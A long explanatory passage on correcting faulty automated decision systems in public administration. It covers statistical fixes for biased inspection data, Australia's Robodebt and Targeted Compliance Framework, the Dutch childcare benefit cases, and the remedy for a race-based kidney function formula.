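If the office knows how likely each claim was to be inspected, it can correct the counts by dividing each fraud found by its probability of inspection, a method known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Suppose each district has 2,000 claims, and a claim had a 40% chance of inspection in A and a 10% chance in B. The 40 frauds found in A then give an estimate of 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100, and the 10 found in B give 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100, so the estimated fraud rate is 5% in both districts.

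Ensign and colleagues used a variant that works with software nobody can alter. They discarded records at random before they reached the program, with a larger share discarded from the place with more patrols. With 80% of inspections in A, the office would keep 20% of the cases from A and 80% of those from B, which leaves about 8 from each. In the simulations, this brought the allocation close to the true crime rates. But the office would discard about 34 of its 50 cases, whereas weighting uses them all.

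Reweighting fails when a claim had no chance of inspection, because the office would have to divide by zero. It is also unreliable when the chance was tiny, because a single fraud counts as 100 if inspectors check 1% of claims. Reweighting also doesn't correct for stricter inspectors in A, who would still appear to find 160 frauds among 2,000 claims.

### Random inspections

Random inspections provide data that reweighting can't. Suppose the office sets aside 200 of its 1,000 inspections for claims picked by lottery, 100 in each district. Every claim then has a known, nonzero chance of inspection. If the same inspectors work in both districts, differences in strictness between the districts disappear as well.

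If the model's choices turn up fraud 15% of the time and random inspections 5%, the office catches 20 fewer frauds a year. Reliable results are also slow to arrive, because with about five frauds expected in each district a year, chance will often produce a split like three in one and seven in the other. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate with confidence takes more than 400 inspections per district, or over four years at this pace.

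About 190 of the 200 people inspected will also have done nothing wrong. That may be acceptable if an inspection means a short phone call, but under the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, the office would risk ruining families to improve its statistics. In other settings, randomisation is unacceptable. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that some murder suspects in New Hampshire are ineligible for bail, and no court would release them at random to see whether they return.

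### Hold-out groups

Random inspections reveal outcomes that already exist, but when the model changes outcomes, the institution needs to treat a group of people without using the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this group a holdout set, and illustrate it with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors use a score to decide who should take aspirin. If analysts retrain the score on data from women whose doctors used it, the data will include high-risk women who stayed well because they took aspirin, and the new score will underestimate the risk to similar women.

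To create a hold-out group, the clinic randomly chooses some women and doesn't calculate a score for them. Their doctors follow the best practice available without a score, and analysts train the next version only on data from these women. Using data from women who had a score but took no aspirin isn't enough, because doctors had a reason for not treating them.

The women in the hold-out group lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that using such a group can still be the more ethical choice, because it confines the harm from poor predictions to the group, while the alternatives spread it over everyone. Under their assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen hold-out group grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the total cost rises at most about fourfold, so the cost per patient falls by about half or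 more. If the clinic never updates the score, or retrains it on treated patients, the total cost grows in proportion to N.

That argument is strongest for large populations and for scores that help people. It does not settle whether a particular woman should be put at a disadvantage to benefit future patients, or whether the clinic needs her consent. Staff can also weaken the comparison by applying patterns they learned from the model to the hold-out group.

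The ethics may be quite different in a benefits office. If a high score mainly leads to stopped payments, claimants in the hold-out group could be better off than everyone else, and the office would have to explain why it still scores the others.

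## Why corrections stop before they reach the system

Random inspections and hold-out groups help an institution find out that its model is wrong, but somebody still has to act on the finding. Before Robodebt began, Australian government lawyers doubted that its income averaging was lawful, yet the government used it for more than four years. Later, another Australian department went on cancelling benefits automatically after Parliament changed the law to require a judgement in each case. Both times the correction existed in legal opinions, rulings or a statute, but staff and software still followed the old procedure.

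### Tribunal rulings on single debts

Australians who disagree with a decision about their benefits can take it to a tribunal for free. During Robodebt this was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies. Its *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that a tribunal member takes the official's place, looks at all the evidence afresh and makes the decision the official should have made. The agency has to follow that decision in the person's case.

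Tribunal members repeatedly set aside debts calculated from averaged income, because a yearly total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The Department of Human Services complied with each decision and did not appeal to a court, but it kept averaging other people's income.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a false debt of A$2,860, like the waitress in the earlier example. If ten of them go to the tribunal and win, the department gives up A$28,600 and can still pursue the other 990 for about A$2.8 million. If it appeals to the Federal Court and loses, it may have to give up all 1,000 debts. As long as few people complain, accepting each defeat is cheaper than risking that loss. Officials may never have reasoned this way, but they had little financial reason to seek a Federal Court ruling.

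The department had a partial excuse, since one tribunal member's ruling does not bind the next and an agency can't rewrite its rules every time it loses. But in 2021, in a case brought by Robodebt recipients, the Federal Court said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's rulings, or by appealing so that a court could settle whether averaging was legal.

The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings on benefits, so other recipients and their advisers could not cite them. The Royal Commission found that neither Human Services nor the Department of Social Services had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials.

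Some of these habits continued after Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024 and found that some treated tribunal cases as a matter for their in-house lawyers. In many cases, an agency sent in the documents but did not attend the hearing. Agencies also learned little from cases they settled before a ruling. The Ombudsman cites the tax office as an alternative because it has long had a formal programme for test cases, which can settle a question that affects many people.

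The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* notes that several of the Royal Commission's recommendations aim to stop officials from ignoring relevant rulings. They include a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions, and the publication of benefits decisions that could affect policy. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, now promises a legal review of every decision the tribunal changes in its *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review*. Such a review would probably have picked up the averaging cases in 2017.

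But an agency can review a ruling and still not follow it. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how Social Services recalculated debts affected by "income apportionment", another way of spreading earnings over time. Two months later the department announced it would keep its own interpretation of the law. The announcement was public, so people with such debts could find out that the method was in dispute.

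Even a person who wins a case sometimes has to wait for the correction. The Indian Sun's *Ombudsman calls for safeguards after unlawful visa cancellation* (2025) reports on a man whose visa the Department of Home Affairs unlawfully cancelled. The department took more than two months to resolve the error, and the Ombudsman asked it to review how it records the outcomes of tribunal and court cases.

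### Legal warnings from 2014 to 2019

The tribunal rulings were one of several warnings about averaging. Until 2019 each of them changed very little.

| When | Warning | What happened to averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services doubt that it is lawful | The proposal to Cabinet no longer mentions it |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members set aside averaged debts | The department complies case by case |
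| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman investigates the scheme | It continues |
| 2018 | An outside law firm drafts advice that it is unlawful | Social Services leaves the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that it cannot prove a debt | The government stops relying on it alone |

After an investigation that could have ended the scheme early, the Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. Anyone who defended averaging could then cite an independent report in its favour. The Royal Commission, in a passage that Tasmanian Times reprinted, called it "disheartening" that neither the Ombudsman nor the tribunal had hindered the scheme.

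In 2018 the head of Human Services raised concerns about the scheme's legality with the department's chief lawyer. The outside advice to Social Services dates from the same year. Leaving it as a draft was convenient because officials could then treat the question as open.

In 2019 Deanna Amato, a recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The case ended on 27 November with orders that both sides accepted. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a review of a different welfare system, quotes the judge's explanation. The official who raised the debt had no material that could support it, so the conclusion that Amato owed money was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". Tribunal members had objected to averaged debts on much the same grounds for over two years. But a defeat in the Federal Court would have put every averaged debt in doubt, and the government gave way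 before the judge made the orders.

### The Dutch courts

In the Dutch childcare benefit cases, the highest court upheld the error for years. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, which heard the final appeals, accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. A lower court that ruled for a parent could expect the Division to overturn its decision. On 23 October 2019 the Division changed its position and held that the tax authority could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid.

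The mother who was 300 euros short would therefore probably have lost her appeal in 2015, whereas the Australian waitress would probably have won hers in 2017. Publishing more rulings would not have helped the Dutch parents, since the published rulings were against them, and making officials follow the courts more closely would have made things worse.

The Dutch arrangement had one advantage over Australia's. When the highest Dutch court changed its interpretation of the law, the new interpretation applied to every parent's case from then on, including those of parents who had never appealed. In Australia, however many people won at the tribunal, their wins did not change how other people's cases were decided.

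### A discretion missing from the software

Since July 2018, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised unemployed people who do not do tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. It uses written rules and no machine learning. Private companies that help people find work set most of the tasks and record most of the failures. Someone who collects five demerits may enter the "Penalty Zone", where they lose one week's benefit for a first failure and two weeks' for a second. After a third, the benefit stops, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

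Until April 2022, the law said that the government "must" cut or cancel the benefit if someone in this zone had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to decide whether the person had an excuse and, if not, whether a penalty was appropriate. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

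The software did not change. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official at Services Australia still decided only whether there was an excuse. If she recorded none, the computer cancelled the benefit at once. She had no opportunity in the system to consider the second question.

This continued until 4 July 2024 and produced 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report on the system, found that 46% of the people affected were First Nations people, compared with 16% of those using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness.

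The first report describes how two agencies overlooked a one-word change to the law. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, believed the amendment would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording, so nobody compared the wording with the software.

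Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021, while the bill was still a draft. Its staff asked about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, the employment department repeated by email that it did not expect any process to change. The bill was before Parliament a month later, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman saw no evidence that Services Australia had pursued the question.

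Routine quality checks did not reveal the error either. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported its decisions, but its staff assumed that the automatic step was lawful. A reviewer could have confirmed that a man had no excuse and that the computer had cancelled his benefit as designed, and still missed that the law now required another decision.

### Ten months from warning to pause

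In September 2023, outside lawyers advising the employment department on another matter noticed the problem. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. It acted before the final advice came in September, so it did better than Social Services had with its draft in 2018. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman argues that the department should have acted once it had the draft. By continuing, it made job seekers bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

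The argument for waiting is that a department must apply the law Parliament passed and should not suspend part of it because of a lawyer's first impression. The Ombudsman partly accepts this and leaves open whether the department should have stopped in September 2023. By March the reasons for stopping were clearly stronger than the reasons for waiting. Wrongly delaying a penalty costs the government little, but someone living on benefits may be unable to pay the rent if her money is wrongly stopped for four weeks.

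Parliament had also tried to guard against this kind of failure. The 2022 law required the head of the department to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding safeguards on matters such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Officials drafted one, but after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported in 2023, they delayed issuing it so that they could align it with the government's wider plans for automated decisions. The Ombudsman points out that the department could have issued the safeguards and revised them later.

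Even an order to stop cancelling payments did not always reach the computer. On 24 September 2024 the department paused a different kind of cancellation, which applied to people who failed to get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. Deloitte reports that the system still cancelled the payments of 45 people between October and December.

### Repairs to a system nobody could fully trace

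Deloitte, a consultancy that the department hired in December 2024, tried to match the framework's rules with the law, government policy and the computer code. The results suggest that the missing discretion was probably not the only mismatch.

| Result for each rule | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear basis in law or policy, and implemented as specified | 83 | 23% |
| Only partly implemented or partly supported | 192 | 52% |
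| Unsupported by law or policy, or missing from the code | 62 | 17% |
| No evidence either way | 31 | 8% |

The matching involved some subjective judgement because the department had so little documentation. A rule in the second row may have worked well enough in practice. Still, for more than three-quarters of the 368 rules, the department could not show that the software did what the law or policy required.

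That made repairs risky. Staff often wrote policy changes and urgent fixes directly into the code, and some told Deloitte that nobody could predict all the effects. The department's own checks had found two faults that wrongly penalised 1,165 people, some of whom it had kept in the Penalty Zone too long. It released corrections for both in August and September 2023, but one introduced a new fault, which penalised another 73 people before staff found it in February 2024. A separate design flaw affected 88 more, bringing the total to 1,326.

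Deloitte dates the department's discovery of the first fault to July 2023, but the Ombudsman says that IT staff identified it in April 2020. Staff may therefore have known about it for three years before anyone checked whom it had harmed. They told Deloitte that, for lack of money, they gave known faults low priority unless the faults directly affected payments. A fault that keeps someone in the Penalty Zone may not affect their payments until they miss an appointment months later.

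Deloitte also noted that the system handles more than 640,000 cases a month, so the 1,326 people affected over five years amount to an error rate below 0.01%. By comparison, people who process data by hand make mistakes in roughly 5% of cases. Deloitte concluded that the errors did not justify suspending the whole framework, although it could give no assurance that the framework worked lawfully.

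The comparison understates the software's errors. It counts only detected errors, and Deloitte could not verify most of the system's rules. The total of 640,000 also includes many people who were in no danger of a penalty. The comparison leaves out the 964 people whose benefits the system cancelled without the required use of discretion. The error rate for that type of cancellation seems to have been 100%, because the software skipped the same step every time.

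### Penalties resume in 2026

The second Ombudsman report covers what the department did for the 964 people. By December 2025 the department had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, averaging about A$1,440, and had repaid 604 people. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman judged its approach not fair or reasonable, because people who wanted to claim more had to find old records to prove losses that the government had caused.

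The same report warns that other types of cancellation may also have had legal faults. It cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of people whose payments were illegally cancelled at more than 300,000. The figure of 964 covers only one provision of the law.

On 19 October 2026 Simon Duggan, who heads the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, confirmed that two of the paused penalties would return a week later. He had made their return conditional on successful tests of the software and better guidance for staff. The department lists the two penalties as cancellations for failing to get back in touch within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work. The computer had kept applying the first of these after the 2024 pause. The penalty behind the 964 cases remains on hold. Duggan (2026), in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*,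 expects it to resume in the first quarter of 2027, with human involvement in key decisions.

The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in a single year before the pause. Welfare advocates object that the government has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decision-making, according to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026). The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft when the penalties returned, more than four years after Parliament required it.

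The department may well have repaired these two procedures, but outsiders have little way to check. Deloitte recommended a register linking the law and policy to the system's rules. If the department published one, a welfare lawyer could look for missing steps.

The government has also set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). More staff will help only if their role also changes. In the unlawful cancellations, a human official already decided whether there was an excuse. She also needed to know that she could choose not to cancel, and she needed software that would carry out that choice.

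### Two findings of corrupt conduct

Officials can also keep an error going by hiding it. The Robodebt Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

In 2015, Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, misled Social Services about averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation.

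According to the Royal Commission, Wilson met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017 and did not tell them about the 2014 legal advice. The Ombudsman's office later received that advice in a document that also contained newer, more favourable advice. It came with an explanation that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging. The Royal Commission found that both statements were false and that Wilson knew it. It also found that officials had deliberately withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have exposed the falsehood, and that the person who wrote the newer advice had been under pressure.

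The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. The commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial, and without them there was too little evidence to meet that standard.

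### What honest officials might have changed

If these deceptions explain why Robodebt lasted so long, then the lack of a system for acting on rulings matters less than it seems. The timing is the strongest evidence for this view. Withnell misled his colleagues just before Cabinet approved the scheme, and Wilson misled the Ombudsman, an outside body, while it was examining the scheme. Most of the scheme's reviews date from early 2017 or later. If the Ombudsman had declared averaging unlawful in April 2017, the government might have dropped it and spared many people a false debt.

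However, honesty in 2017 could not have achieved much more than that. An Ombudsman can only make recommendations, and ministers were already defending the scheme in public. The Ombudsman's office had also seen the text of the 2014 advice by the end and could have sought its own legal opinion on whether averaging complied with the law.

The department was a party to every tribunal case, so it had access to the rulings. Some officials may have wanted to keep them quiet, but even an honest junior lawyer could close a file without the policy changing, because there was no procedure for passing rulings on. The Australian Government blames failures in both the public service and outside checks and balances, and says these outside checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court became involved.

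The Targeted Compliance Framework gives some idea of how long an error can last without a cover-up. The Ombudsman attributes the missing discretion to mistaken assumptions and poor consultation. The error lasted 27 months, including ten after the department was warned. Robodebt continued for about five years after the first legal doubts. Concealment probably explains some of the difference, but the expected savings would have made even honest officials reluctant to stop. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule lasted for years with the open approval of the highest court.

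Concealment therefore seems to explain how the scheme got past Cabinet and the Ombudsman much better than it explains why the tribunal rulings had so little effect. New rules on what departments must tell Cabinet and the Ombudsman address the first problem, but they would not have prompted anyone to compare the word "may" with a line of code.

An honest proposal in 2015 might not have protected the waitress either, because it could have led the government to ask Parliament to legalise averaging. Public debate might have stopped the plan. But if Parliament had agreed, her A$2,860 debt would have been just as false, and the tribunal would have had to uphold it.

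## Repairing decisions already made

A new statute or a court ruling can stop an agency from making more wrong decisions, but it usually leaves the old ones on file. Remediation means finding the people whom those decisions wronged and recalculating, refunding or compensating. Its success depends largely on whether officials can still work out the right answer from their records. The benefits office can run the school cook's old claim through its corrected model, but the Australian waitress's file holds only a yearly total of A$13,000, so officials can't calculate from it what she earned each fortnight.

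| Past decisions | Could officials work out the right answer from their files? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time of American kidney patients | Usually, if they could find an old blood test | Earlier start dates |
| Robodebt | Not from yearly totals | Refunds and cancelled debts |
| Australian debts from "income apportionment" | For two-thirds of the affected debts in a sample | A law making the old method valid, and payments of up to A$600 |
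| Dutch childcare benefit | Sometimes, but not the losses that followed | At least 30,000 euros per recognised parent |

### The race term in a kidney test

Kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine out of the blood. Doctors measure the creatinine in a blood sample and use a formula to estimate how fast the kidneys are filtering. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower number means worse kidney function.

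From 1999, the common formulas included the patient's race. For Black patients, one formula multiplied the result by 1.21 and a later one by 1.159, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. The stated reason was that Black people have more muscle on average, and therefore more creatinine in their blood at the same level of kidney function. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a misconception without evidence.

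In the United States, a patient on the kidney transplant list starts accumulating waiting time when her eGFR falls to 20 or she starts dialysis. Suppose a Black patient would have an eGFR of 18 without the race term. The later formula multiplies this by 1.159 to get 20.9, so her waiting time doesn't start. Her result without the race term has to fall to 17.3 first (20 ÷ 1.159), or to 16.5 under the older formula. If she loses two points a year, the later formula delays the start of her waiting time by about 16 months and the older one by about 21.

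*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) found such a delay in data on 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. It also found that the common estimates of kidney function matched direct measurements poorly. The figure without the race term is therefore correct under the new rules, but it is still only an estimate.

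In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula that needs only creatinine, age and sex. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, has banned formulas with a race term since July 2022.

The ban applied only to new estimates, so waiting-time start dates already set using the old formula stayed on record. A patient whose waiting time should have started in July 2019, but had started in March 2021, remained 20 months behind. Waiting time is a major factor in who gets the next kidney, and as OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* explains, the network's rules gave patients no way to regain the lost time.

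### Moving the start dates back

UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* describes a rule that took effect on 5 January 2023. The rule required every kidney transplant centre, within a year, to search its list for Black patients who should have qualified sooner and apply to have their waiting-time start dates moved earlier. An early version of the proposal had made participation voluntary.

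The network could not tell the centres which patients to look for, because it had never recorded which formula each centre used. According to OPTN's *For professionals*, a centre had to find a test from before the patient's current start date whose result was above 20 with the race term and 20 or less without it. Staff were to search their own records, then ask the patient's kidney specialist and the patient. The network wanted this proof because patients of any race can reach the list late, and it meant to make up only for delays the formula had caused.

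Once staff had the test, recalculating took almost no work. Before 2021, laboratories typically printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, so the correct number was often already on the report. If a report gave only the higher number, staff could rerun the old formula on the same blood test and select "non-Black".

In the first year, 13,528 patients regained waiting time, according to *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, written for the network (Howell, 2024). The median gain was 1.7 years per listing, a quarter of the listings gained 2.9 years or more, and the largest gain was 21 years. A later study, led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi, followed the list until June 2025. By then 21,119 patients had regained a total of 51,061 years, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from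 a race-based kidney test* (2026).

The transplant rate among Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the rule took effect and then slowly declined. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund said the curve flattened because the policy had made up for a past wrong. Getting onto the waiting list remains hard.

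Kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list moves others down. Khazanchi's team found no significant change in the transplant rate of other patients, and a commentary published with the study took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed them. That is probably right for any one patient. But other patients outnumber Black patients on the list by more than two to one, so a drop in their rate too small to detect could still account for many of the extra transplants.

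### Patients whom the search missed

Fewer than a third of Black patients on the kidney transplant waiting list got any time back, which surprised Khazanchi. Glasgow (2026) reports in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* that a separate study of the first year, by Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado, found that 32% of Black patients' listings got time back.

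Obayemi and colleagues studied what happened at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. The network's list included 274 Black patients for the centre to check.

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Got time back | 109 |
| Staff found no qualifying test result | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The missing test results for the 104 patients are hard to interpret. Some patients may never have had a blood test before their kidneys failed. The formula cannot have delayed them, because nobody applied it to them, though they had other reasons to complain about their care. Others probably had tests at an emergency department or an independent laboratory whose records Northwestern could not see. The centre cannot use its own files to distinguish the two groups, and neither group gets anything under the rule.

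Schold suspects that a remedy based on old records favours patients with better access to care, because they probably had more old test results. At Northwestern, though, the patients who got time back did not differ significantly from the rest in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation. With 274 patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

All 230 active transplant centres certified that they had completed the required search, but the rule did not specify how thorough the search had to be. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) sets out a stricter version, in force since September 2025. Centres must now record which sources they check and tell each patient the outcome.

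Even a perfect search would have left some people without a remedy. Extra waiting time does not help someone who has already had a transplant, however many needless years she spent on dialysis. It also does not help patients who died before reaching a list, after inflated results kept their doctors from referring them.

### Refunding Robodebt

Australian officials had no alternative figure on record for what each Robodebt recipient owed. To calculate one, they would have needed payslips from employers or from the recipients themselves, who had often failed to find them when first asked. Asking recipients again would have repeated one of the scheme's main faults.

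In May 2020 the government decided that the department would cancel debts based on averaged income, because they had no legal basis, and refund any money it had collected. This test was simpler because staff needed to know only whether a debt used averaging, which their systems could show. The government refunded about A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

This was generous to people who really had been overpaid. The man in the earlier example who hid A$500 of earnings every fortnight would get his A$5,200 back too. The alternative was to keep money from hundreds of thousands of people because of a calculation that proved nothing, so the generosity seems justified for the sake of speed. The department could still hold people to a debt it had recalculated from better evidence.

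### Compensation for what the debts did

A refund returns the money but does not undo other harm the debt caused in the meantime, such as a high-interest loan, a lost tenancy or a breakdown. A class action over Robodebt first settled in 2021, and the settlement paid out about A$112 million the next year. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence the recipients' lawyers had not seen, and two recipients, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked the Federal Court to reopen the settlement.

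The government agreed to pay more, and the court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the settlement scheme.

No file can show what would have happened to someone without the debt. The settlement therefore offers a choice between a small fixed sum and an attempt to prove the actual loss. Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told recipients roughly what to expect:

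| | Fixed payment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Person who paid some of a false debt | A$750 to A$1,750 | Proven financial loss, plus up to A$20,000 for the distress it caused and up to A$50,000 for injury or mental illness |
| Person who paid nothing, or no more than a later recalculation showed they owed | A$350 to A$1,000, with evidence of harm | The same |
| Expected dates | October 2026 to March 2027 | From mid-2028 |

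People seeking compensation for a psychiatric illness need support from a medical practitioner and will wait for payment until more than eight years after the government stopped averaging. Close relatives of people who died can also claim if the debt contributed to the death and the relatives became ill as a result.

Compensation goes only to people who registered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people affected did so. The lawyers proposed paying A$71.25 million of the compensation to the company that funded the appeal, which would leave each registered person an average of about A$3,200.

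SBS News also says Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to be the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. If so, most of it is money the government had no right to.

People can't claim if they answered the letters with payslips or other income details that let the department calculate their debts without averaging a yearly total. Klapdor points out in *Miscalculation*, an article from Australia's Parliamentary Library, that many of these debts probably contain a different error, much older than Robodebt.

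### Income apportionment

From at least 1991 until December 2020, Australian benefits staff used a method called income apportionment. Payslips often covered days in two benefit fortnights without showing which days the person had worked. In those cases, staff manually spread the pay evenly over the payslip's period, so that part of it counted in each fortnight. The law generally did not allow this, but for decades hardly anyone questioned it.

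The method resembled Robodebt's averaging, but it spread a single payslip over a few weeks instead of a year's pay over 26 fortnights. The errors were therefore smaller, and they occurred in both directions. The table uses the same simplified income test as the waitress example, in which a recipient loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. In both rows, the payslip's period is split evenly between two fortnights.

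| Actual earnings | Correct loss of benefit | Income after apportionment | Loss of benefit after apportionment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$400 on the payslip, all earned in the first fortnight | A$150 | A$200 and A$200 | A$100 |
| A$100 on the payslip, all earned in the first fortnight, and A$300 from another job in the second | A$100 | A$50 and A$350 | A$125 |

In the first row, spreading the pay lets the person use the A$100 allowance twice, so the resulting debt is A$50 too low. In the second row, spreading the pay moves A$50 out of a fortnight in which the allowance covered it, so the debt is A$25 too high.

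Officials at first thought about 100,000 debts might be affected. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment*, an analysis of the government's options, raises the estimate to about 5.5 million debts of 3 million people, worth A$4.4 billion in total. The debts are 19 years old on average, and people have fully repaid 97% of them.

Services Australia sampled 970 debts to find out how much the error mattered. Staff had used apportionment in 614 of them, or 63%. For 409 of those 614, the file held enough information to recalculate the debt without contacting an employer or a bank.

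| Result of recalculation | Debts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Debt fell, but the person still owed something | 243 | 59% |
| Debt fell to zero or below | 29 | 7% |
| Debt rose | 126 | 31% |
| No change | 11 | 3% |

The median change was less than A$100. The sample included only debts from after 2003, and Klapdor describes official samples in which staff could recalculate only a small proportion of cases. The two-thirds figure may therefore be too optimistic for the whole 5.5 million.

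### Twenty-six million hours

Services Australia says that it takes an average of 7.5 hours to recalculate a simple debt and 30 hours to recalculate a complex one. If 63% of the 5.5 million debts are affected, that makes about 3.5 million recalculations. Even if every one of them were simple, the work would take

0.63 × 5,500,000 × 7.5 hours ≈ 26 million hours.

At 1,700 working hours a year, that is more than 15,000 years of one person's work. This estimate excludes the time needed to establish that apportionment played no part in the other 2 million debts.

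The Department of Social Services values an hour of an employer's time at A$85.17 when it estimates the burden of regulation. At that rate, a simple recalculation costs about A$640, almost twice the median debt of A$330 and more than six times the median error. The department also expected to send 2.6 million requests to employers and banks for records they might no longer have.

Its analysis compares six options. They differ greatly in what officials would have to find out.

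| Option | What officials need to know about each debt | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing | About 160,000 suspended recoveries and reviews stay suspended |
| Cancel and refund every debt that might be affected | Where to send the money | About A$4 billion in refunds, mostly of genuine overpayments |
| Recalculate every affected debt | Income in each fortnight | Years of work for thousands of staff, and some debts rise |
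| Make the method lawful retrospectively | Nothing | No redress |
| Do that and take up to A$200 off suspended debts | Whether the debt is suspended | Nothing for people who have already repaid |
| Do that and pay people who apply | Whether staff used apportionment, and the size of the debt | People who don't apply get nothing |

The government chose the last option. The new law makes the old calculations valid, so the department no longer has to correct them. In return, people with affected debts from between September 2003 and December 2020 have a year to apply for a payment of up to A$600 per debt. Services Australia bases the payment on the size of the debt rather than the size of the error, which it could find only by recalculating the debt. So people whose debts were too low because of apportionment can also get a payment.

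The payments will probably cover only a minority of the affected debts. The department's best guess was that 900,000 people would apply for payments on 1.6 million debts, and that nearly 600,000 of those debts would turn out to be unaffected. That leaves about a million payments for some 3.5 million affected debts.

### Objections to validating the method

The government asked Parliament to approve income apportionment decades after staff began using it. People who had been overcharged could no longer argue that their debts were legally wrong, and most had never known that they could.

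Welfare organisations wanted the government to cancel debts instead. The Australian Council of Social Service asked it to cancel all affected debts, and Economic Justice Australia asked it to cancel those that people still owed. The department replied that more than 90% of affected debts would still exist after a correct calculation, and that a general waiver would be unfair to people who had to repay debts unaffected by the error.

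The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson (2025), in *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025*, disputes the second point, arguing that it may be fair to treat the two groups differently because an agency broke the law in calculating one group's debts but not the other's. In 2023 he suggested that a large-scale waiver might be the fairest solution if individual reviews would take years longer. He accepts that the payments will give some relief, but doubts that 12 months is long enough to reach everyone who is eligible.

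His argument is strongest for the 148,000 debts on which the department had suspended recovery. Some of these debtors had waited for years and had trouble getting a loan or a job because of the unresolved debt. But the debts averaged A$7,880, so cancelling them would have cost more than A$1.1 billion to make up for errors that were mostly far smaller than the debts themselves. A fixed payment for the delay would have been easier to justify. The department considered one, but only up to A$200.

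For a typical repaid debt, few alternatives would work better than the government's solution. A payment of a few hundred dollars exceeds the median error, arrives sooner than a recalculation would, and can't increase what anyone owes. The solution works much less well for people whose debts had unusually large errors. They may refuse the payment and go to court, but few are likely to do that over a debt from 2006.

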